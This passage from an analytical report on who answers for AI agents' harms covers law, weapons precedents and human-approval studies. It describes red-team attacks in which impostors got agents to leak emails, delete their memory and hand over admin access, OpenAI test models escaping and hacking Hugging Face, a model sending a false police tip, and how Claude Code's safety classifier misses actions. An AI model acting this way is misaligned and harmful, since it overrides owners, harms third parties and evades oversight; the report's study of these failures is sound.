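The agent at PocketOS worked for one customer, but many agents also read messages from people they do not work for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six such agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat channels, stored memory and a computer's command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who configured it and could change its permissions, so the owner was both deployer and main user. The agents could run any command on their own virtual machines and edit their own standing instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers sent them messages and tried to make them misbehave.

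The agents carried out most requests from strangers that did not look openly harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and got a list of 124 emails from an agent's mailbox, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when asked for the email itself.

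The agents were just as inconsistent in identifying their owners. A researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel they had already been using, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID did not match and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier exchange, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings and handed over administrative access.

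The agents also refused to forge the sender of an email, to alter stored messages without going through the mail program, and to obey more than a dozen messages disguised as system commands. One agent warned another, unprompted, that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation. The study looked for weaknesses, so it shows that the agents' failures can happen, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the lack of what they call a stakeholder model, a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully.

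Blame is easier to assign when a deceitful stranger is involved. The impostor intended the deletion, and intending a harm is the clearest ground for blame. Sparrow's list of candidates for blame (the programmer, the commander and the machine) doesn't include such a person.

Blame is harder to assign when the stranger is honest or careless. In one of the study's cases, a researcher told an agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The owner had not given the agent a tool for deleting single emails. The agent suggested resetting the whole mail account as a "nuclear" option, the researcher agreed and then confirmed, and the agent wiped its own mail set-up. The secret was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall everything. The researcher had no authority to approve the reset, and the owner had never heard about the request. Shapira and colleagues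 leave open who is responsible in such cases. The middle position on risk suggests that an owner who connects an agent to the public with unrestricted powers has reason to expect trouble of this sort, even without knowing who will cause it. Owners have more reason to expect it now that researchers have published such results.

### Who else is involved, and can anyone find them?

Autonomous weapons would also have raised the "many hands" problem, because they would have had many makers and users. But armies have a chain of command, which sets out what each person must check and whom they answer to. The parties behind a language model agent are often connected only by terms of service that few people read. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that several agents may interact to produce a result that none would have produced alone, which increases the number of parties involved.

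In one respect, however, a language model's developer has more control than a weapon's manufacturer. A manufacturer may never see a missile again after handing it over, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers processes every step the agent takes. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 kept breaking off with an "unknown error" when its owner asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. *Agents of Chaos* attributes this to interference by the model's Chinese provider. That was a poor use of the provider's power, but it shows that a provider can stop an agent in the middle of a task. A company that can do so over politically awkward news can hardly claim that it had no control at all. That claim is much stronger for a developer whose model people download and run on their own computers.

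Anonymous deployers raise a different difficulty. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that may have no human operator, and it warns that responsibility could become too diffuse to be effective. Far more often, an agent will have an operator whom nobody can identify. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, and somebody defamed by one of those agents might learn only its username. That person is as badly off as if there were a true responsibility gap, but somebody did set the agent up and may well be to blame. The victim lacks a way to trace them, which is a practical problem and probably easier to solve than Matthias's. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity one of the priorities of a new standards programme.

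## How have courts and governments assigned liability for what agents do?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) starts, like Matthias, from behaviour that nobody can fully anticipate, and asks whether developers and deployers should pay for the harm anyway. Unlike moral blame, which is a judgment that somebody did wrong, legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or put something right, and lawmakers can impose it on people who did nothing wrong. For example, if a shop's delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the shop must pay, however well it chose and trained the driver.

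Four areas of law matter most for agents:

- Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show what a careful person or company would have done differently.
- Strict liability makes people pay even if they were careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of flying rubble from someone's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger.
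- Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defect in its product causes. The victim must prove the defect, but often need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.
- Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. It binds a company to contracts that its representatives make within their authority, and it makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

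The law can hold someone liable even when no one is morally responsible. Under strict liability, a tiger's owner must pay for a bite even if nobody could have predicted it. Negligence leaves part of the gap open, because a defendant who had no reason to expect that kind of harm, or no reasonable way to prevent it, owes nothing. How much of Matthias's responsibility gap remains in law therefore depends largely on which rule a judge applies.

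### What courts have decided

The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea.

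In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) sees the case as a possible precedent for holding that a company has a duty of care over the chatbots it uses. The precedent is weak because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A search engine that lists other people's pages can often say that it didn't write the words, but Google could not say so here because its system had composed new sentences. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

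Both rulings concern statements that a company's own system made to the public. The rulings apply easily to an agent that answers customers and promises them refunds. They are less useful when an agent damages the property of someone who never dealt with it, or when the developer and the deployer are different companies and each blames the other.

American courts have also had to ask whether an AI system is a product at all, since product liability does not normally extend to services or ideas. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerns a 14-year-old who died by suicide. According to George Mason University (2026), the core allegation is that a chatbot's personalised content contributed to the boy's decision. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed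 in it. The ruling was preliminary and did not establish that the company was liable. Still, the distinction between design and ideas would fit many complaints about agents. For example, a coding tool that lets a model delete a database without asking anyone has a questionable design, regardless of what the model wrote.

### Two statutes

California's AB 316 addresses the responsibility gap almost explicitly. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law would rule out the argument attributed to Air Canada.

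The statute removes only one excuse. The victim still has to establish a ground for liability, and the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and whether somebody else was at fault. A developer who cannot blame the agent could therefore still argue that nobody could have expected the harm, which is closer to what Matthias meant. Srinivasan (2026) adds that the statute assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and recommends that policymakers require records that let a court trace what happened. That chain leaves out Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.

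The European Union has chosen a stricter rule for a narrower set of harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the previous directive, from 1985. A victim must show that the software was defective and caused damage, but need not show carelessness. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect once the victim has shown that one is likely. A directive works through national laws, so victims may have to wait in a country that has missed the deadline for passing them.

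Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt. PocketOS would have got nothing, because it is a company and the data was commercial. Someone whose agent lost their savings by buying the wrong shares would also get nothing, because that loss is purely financial. The directive is therefore much more useful to people injured by robots than to most people a language model agent is likely to harm.

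### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The United States has no federal statute on liability for agents, and in 2026 the Trump administration argued that the country did not need one yet. On 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, said it was not the time for new laws. He also objected to language that makes agents sound human, because companies could use it to avoid liability for results they had caused. He compared agents to tools, saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

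The comparison fits an agent that follows its instructions, but the difficult cases involve agents that do something nobody told them to do, as at PocketOS. Ferguson's conclusion can hold without the comparison, because an agent with no money and no legal standing cannot take over anybody's liability, however independently it behaves. The chair also stressed that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced.

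Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. This policy depends on creators being liable under existing law, and several legal scholars doubt that they are.

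Ryan Calo of the University of Washington expects courts to refuse strict liability for AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Victims would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, and the industry has few settled standards of care. But Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without inspecting the software. A court might similarly infer fault if an agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

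Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. A developer that took every sensible precaution would owe nothing, and the victim would bear the loss. Better evidence about the accident would not close this legal part of the responsibility gap. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The titles of two articles in Just Security reflect scholars' doubts about current law: Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) and, in December, Carolina Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026). Rossini argues that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

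There are good reasons to single out developers. A developer usually has no contract with the person harmed, and it can argue that the deployer chose the tools and the user chose the task. The deployer can reply that it did not train the model. If the model is free to download, the developer may not even know that the deployer exists. Developers can still be sued for negligence, but each defendant can blame another, and the dispute adds to the victim's legal costs.

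Writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Weil agreed that existing law does too little to deter very large harms. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a lawsuit threatens it equally whether its agent might do ten billion dollars of damage or ten trillion. Weil proposed awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

Members of Congress have proposed both kinds of rule. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard that resembles negligence. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, so it would close the gap that Hawthorne describes, while the Senate bill would not.

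### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had developed the models, deployed them and given them their task, so it was clear which company to sue. The dispute is about the legal basis for holding it liable.

| Who could act against OpenAI | Possible ground | Main difficulty |
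|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking law; negligence | Hacking law looks for intent or knowledge, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence |
| Owners of the five customer datasets that the agents accessed | Negligence; privacy law | They would have to show that the access harmed them |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit (has sued) | California's hacking and unfair-competition laws | The agents did not break into its systems, so it needs to show a loss of its own |
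| California's attorney general (has sued) | Unfair competition; public nuisance | The state must prove that OpenAI misled the public or endangered it |
| The FTC (has opened an investigation) | Federal consumer protection law | It must show deception or an unfair practice that injures consumers |

The nonprofit, LASST, filed its complaint on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused the access, without permission. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST argues that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, and points to OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards against hacking for the test. LASST wants a court order to stop such conduct and says it has had to divert work and resources to the incident. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026)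 in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

LASST also relies on AB 316. The statute should stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own, but it does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew. Federal law has the same problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only if a person intentionally accesses a computer, and Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are badly equipped to cover agents. The offence depends on a state of mind that no human may have had, which is the closest thing in current law to the gap that Sparrow described.

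The suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November largely avoids that problem by relying on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. If the state proves this, the second step of Matthias's argument fails for OpenAI. The company may not have foreseen that its agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but it had reason to expect that they would escape and do damage somewhere.

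OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reply may persuade a judge that OpenAI is no worse than its rivals, but it will make it harder for any of them to call the next incident unforeseeable.

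The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a violation, each defendant would owe $1.75 million, a very small sum for OpenAI. The penalties would be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The state has also asked for the profits from the alleged violations and for an order that OpenAI change its practices. The order would probably matter most, since it could require the company to prevent future intrusions.

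### The false tip in Philadelphia

Also in July 2026, during testing, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

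Anthropic, like OpenAI, was both developer and deployer, so there is again an obvious defendant, but hardly anyone has grounds to sue it. The city lost a little police time, and American courts usually do not let a city recover the ordinary cost of police work from whoever carelessly caused it. Prosecutors would also have trouble, because the crime of making a false report generally requires someone who knows the report is false. The strongest claim would belong to a real person who was accused in such a tip and then arrested. That person could sue for negligence and perhaps for defamation, although the law gives some protection to statements people make to the police.

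In this case, somebody can be criticised but a court has little to compensate, which is the reverse of a responsibility gap. Lawsuits are a poor way to deter mistakes that happen to do no damage, even when the same mistake could ruin someone's life another time. A government that relies on lawsuits therefore needs another way to learn of near misses. The administration seems to have partly accepted this. Stanciuc reports that after Anthropic's disclosure, a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

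### Could the law treat software as an employee?

Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires a human writer is liable for the writer's errors, and it would be odd if the company could avoid that liability by using a machine instead. In the United States, a judge would have to apply the rules of agency to AI by analogy, because the *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, excludes computer programs. It treats them as instruments of the people who use them, much as Ferguson does.

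The rules of agency law work best for contracts. Suppose a traveller's agent buys a ticket for ten times the price the traveller had in mind. A court could ask what authority the traveller had given the agent, and whether the airline could reasonably assume that the agent was allowed to spend so much, which lawyers call apparent authority. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the American law firm FKKS, applies both ideas to consumers' agents and adds that the answer may depend on what confirmations the software asked for. The firm finds no settled answer to whether a person has agreed to terms of use that only their agent has read.

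The rules are less helpful for accidents and crimes. Axios reports a case from Australia in which a user wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. The user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer. An employer is normally liable only if an employee committed a wrong in the course of the work. To apply that rule here, a court would have to decide whose employee the agent was and whether software can commit a wrong, perhaps by asking how a human assistant should have behaved. When one employer lends a worker to another, judges often look for the person who controlled the work at the time. In this case that might be the user, who knew the least about what the agent could do.

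Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examined the analogy most closely in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He used the law and economics of agency to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to software. The agent may know things the person doesn't, has discretion over how to do the task, may not be loyal, and may pass work to other agents. These problems describe real failures well. For example, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* that obeyed whichever stranger sounded most urgent had a loyalty problem.

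Kolt was much less confident about the usual remedies, such as paying, monitoring and dismissing workers. Wages and the threat of dismissal don't motivate software, and agents can be too fast, too numerous and too opaque for people to monitor properly. Crootof had made a similar objection to treating an autonomous weapon as a soldier. Kolt concluded that agents need new technical and legal arrangements, including ways to make their activity visible and to assign liability for it.

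Visibility is the most urgent of these, because every rule of liability needs a defendant. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center points out that one agent may divide a task among thousands of others, making it hard for anyone to reconstruct who decided what. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to use medieval English animal law as a different model. They sort AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether anyone answers for them. In their scheme, a city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, software that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, a freely copied model of low risk is a fox, and a dangerous system that nobody controls or answers for is a wolf.

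Dog-owner liability has an advantage over employment law because a court only has to identify the owner, not decide whether the dog did wrong or exceeded its authority. Farrar's article presents the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, but California easily named the owner, so the agents were more like escaped pit bulls. Anonymous agents like those on Moltbook would fit the wolf scenario if they became dangerous.

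interface, a European think tank, looks to self-driving cars and cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind it once the car drives itself well enough. British law also lets an injured person claim from the car's insurer first and leaves the insurer to pursue the manufacturer. The victim is spared the argument over fault, but only because cars have number plates and their owners must insure them. Agents generally have neither, so lawmakers who want to copy the scheme would first have to require registration and insurance, and decide which of the millions of agents are dangerous enough to need them.

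## Does a person who approves each action control the agent?

A person who approves each action may not control the agent, because they may only confirm what it proposes. People who worked on automated weapons and aircraft warned about this problem with having a human in the loop long before anyone used a language model agent. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it properly. After an accident, a court may well still decide that the user who clicked "approve" was in control.

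### Two friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system that identifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years of work with the system, mostly as an Army psychologist. Early studies suggested the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because it handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army came to rely on it anyway after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew too fast for a person to manage every step.

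In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both people on board. The crew's radar display had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for a friendly identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

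According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly and to trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If the crew that fired on the Tornado had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

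Automation bias was only part of the cause. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew. The Patriot's software used a very broad description of anti-radiation missiles, meant to cover types from all over the world, and the descending jet matched it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider airspace. They had one way to check the system's classification, and it gave the same result. A more sceptical crew could have held fire for longer, but would have had little other information to use.

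After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra human check before any further launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The extra check gave the director no control, because the director didn't realise the order would cause a launch.

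The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed to how rare real targets had been. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Trusting the software would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but not in Iraq, where almost everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

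Hawley doubted that having a person at the console was enough to control Patriot. The system already had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. But Hawley also warned against supervising too closely, since a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who insisted on checking every shot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also describes the balance between human and machine decisions as difficult to achieve. Armies face the same difficulty when officers review targets that software proposes.

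### The nearest person takes the blame

An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this reasoning hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The reprimand is a good example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator is the nearest person to the accident, but may have had little control over what the system did.

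One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up when it should have gone down, and the crew never recovered from the stall. American headlines blamed the pilots. Elish pointed out that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying by hand. Research on pilots has found that their awareness generally falls as automation increases and that they lose skills they don't use, which leaves them least prepared when they have to take over.

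The same happened on the road in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software did not recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's set-up disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. Yet the local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and the safety driver, who had been looking down, faced possible criminal charges.

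Elish did not claim that operators are always innocent or always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of the overdoses.

A user who approves an agent's commands could easily end up in a moral crumple zone, because the program can record the approval and the deployer can present that record as evidence. Blaming the user would sometimes be fair, since someone who reads a command to erase a database, understands it and approves it has knowingly taken the risk. But a deployer that knows its users approve nearly every request has reason to expect that they will approve a disastrous one. Whether it is fair to blame the user therefore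 depends partly on how well people review such requests, which can be measured.

### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. According to the company's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent's manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews actions instead. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

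A Patriot crew had a minute to decide, whereas Claude Code in manual mode can wait hours for an answer. If time pressure were the only reason people approve a machine's proposals without checking them, approval should work much better for agents than it did for missiles.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that compared people with the automated check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

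Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command must both pass the check and get the tester's approval, 943 of the 1,053 commands are stopped, or 89.6%. The check alone stops 937, so adding the person stops only 6 more, a gain of about half a percentage point. The user also has to answer the approval requests, possibly dozens or hundreds a day.

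The person contributes less than one would expect from the 13.6%. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as alert to those commands as they were to the rest. The commands that the check missed seem to have been hard for people to recognise too, which makes people a poor backup for it.

Refusals also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's results stayed level. This looks like the loss of vigilance that Hawley described. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

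### How far to trust the trial

Most of the trial's weaknesses probably made the testers perform worse than programmers would on their own work. The code was unfamiliar, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A programmer at PocketOS would have had more reason to read a command that deleted a storage volume. Each person received only one planted request, so the trial also couldn't show whether people become more careful after a first mistake.

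Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to promote it. It says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the result easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could use to do harm, a limit that someone sets before the work starts.

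The check has done worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the check let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, if a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

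The user knows better than any classifier what they meant by "clean up". The paid testers had no project of their own, so they had little chance to use this advantage in the trial. Some of the 52 actions were in the set because an employee had refused them. So people do catch some dangerous commands in real work, but we can't tell from these cases how many they miss.

Records of real use also favour the check, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

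Many people who nominally use manual approval no longer approve each action. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Deployers therefore often can't count on users to approve each action.

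### People turn down plans more than commands

Claude Code users accept 97% of requests for single actions. This doesn't by itself prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them. Similarly, a perfect Patriot crew in 2003 would have held fire at nearly everything in the sky. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

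The difference is too large for people to be simply accepting whatever a machine proposes. Plans appear less often, describe the work in ordinary language, and arrive before the agent has changed anything. Most importantly, users can compare a plan with what they want. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean catching a danger, since users may have changed their minds or disliked the design. Still, they are clearly reading plans and affecting what happens next.

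However, reviewing larger decisions does not guarantee control. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the common assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In its randomised trial, 50 professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advice programme for farms. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the farming cooperative in the task was fictional, and the analysts had to recommend either expanding the programme or ending it.

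In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, analysts working with an agent made four choices between defensible options, such as how to measure productivity, on the way to a final recommendation. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured each time. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it. The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

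Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial was also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a weaker effect, about 17 percentage points, which may have been due to chance. But the result on the four choices is strong enough to be worrying, because if a coin flip settles most of an analysis, the analyst has reviewed the work without controlling it.

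The analysts had no farms and no views of their own about the programme, whereas people reviewing a plan for their own software usually know what the software is for. That may explain why the analysts mostly went along with the agent and the software reviewers often objected. On matters of judgment, people could therefore take the simple precaution of writing down their preferred answer before asking the agent for one.

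Human review therefore seems to work best when people make few decisions and know something relevant that the machine doesn't. People who approve every command have to make many decisions, usually with little information. At PocketOS, for example, a request showing only the deletion command might not have helped. Crane would have had a real choice if the request had shown that the command would delete the live database and its backups.

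Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic leaves routine commands to the automated check but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible as long as approval requests are rare enough for users to pay attention to them, because someone who has already approved 50 harmless requests is less likely to examine the next one carefully.

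## Can meaningful human control be specified for an agent with open-ended tasks?

Campaigners for meaningful human control over weapons wanted more than a person clicking "approve". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. These premises rule out both cases but don't establish how much control is enough.

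People can specify what a language model agent may access or affect and who is accountable for it. But they can't fully specify what counts as doing an open-ended task well, because the agent works out part of that itself.

### Why states could agree on the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. The group's *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) pointed to a contradiction in British policy. A minister had just told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system assessed its targets properly. The government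 could hold both positions because it had never defined human control.

Article 36 proposed three requirements for every individual attack. The people responsible need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group added that merely setting the parameters of a weapon's mission was "clearly not sufficient".

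The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it required. *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, a government that wanted a person to control each attack could use the same phrase as one that thought general control over a weapon system, through careful testing and planning, was enough. States could also use the phrase to discuss what people should do without first agreeing on which weapons count as autonomous.

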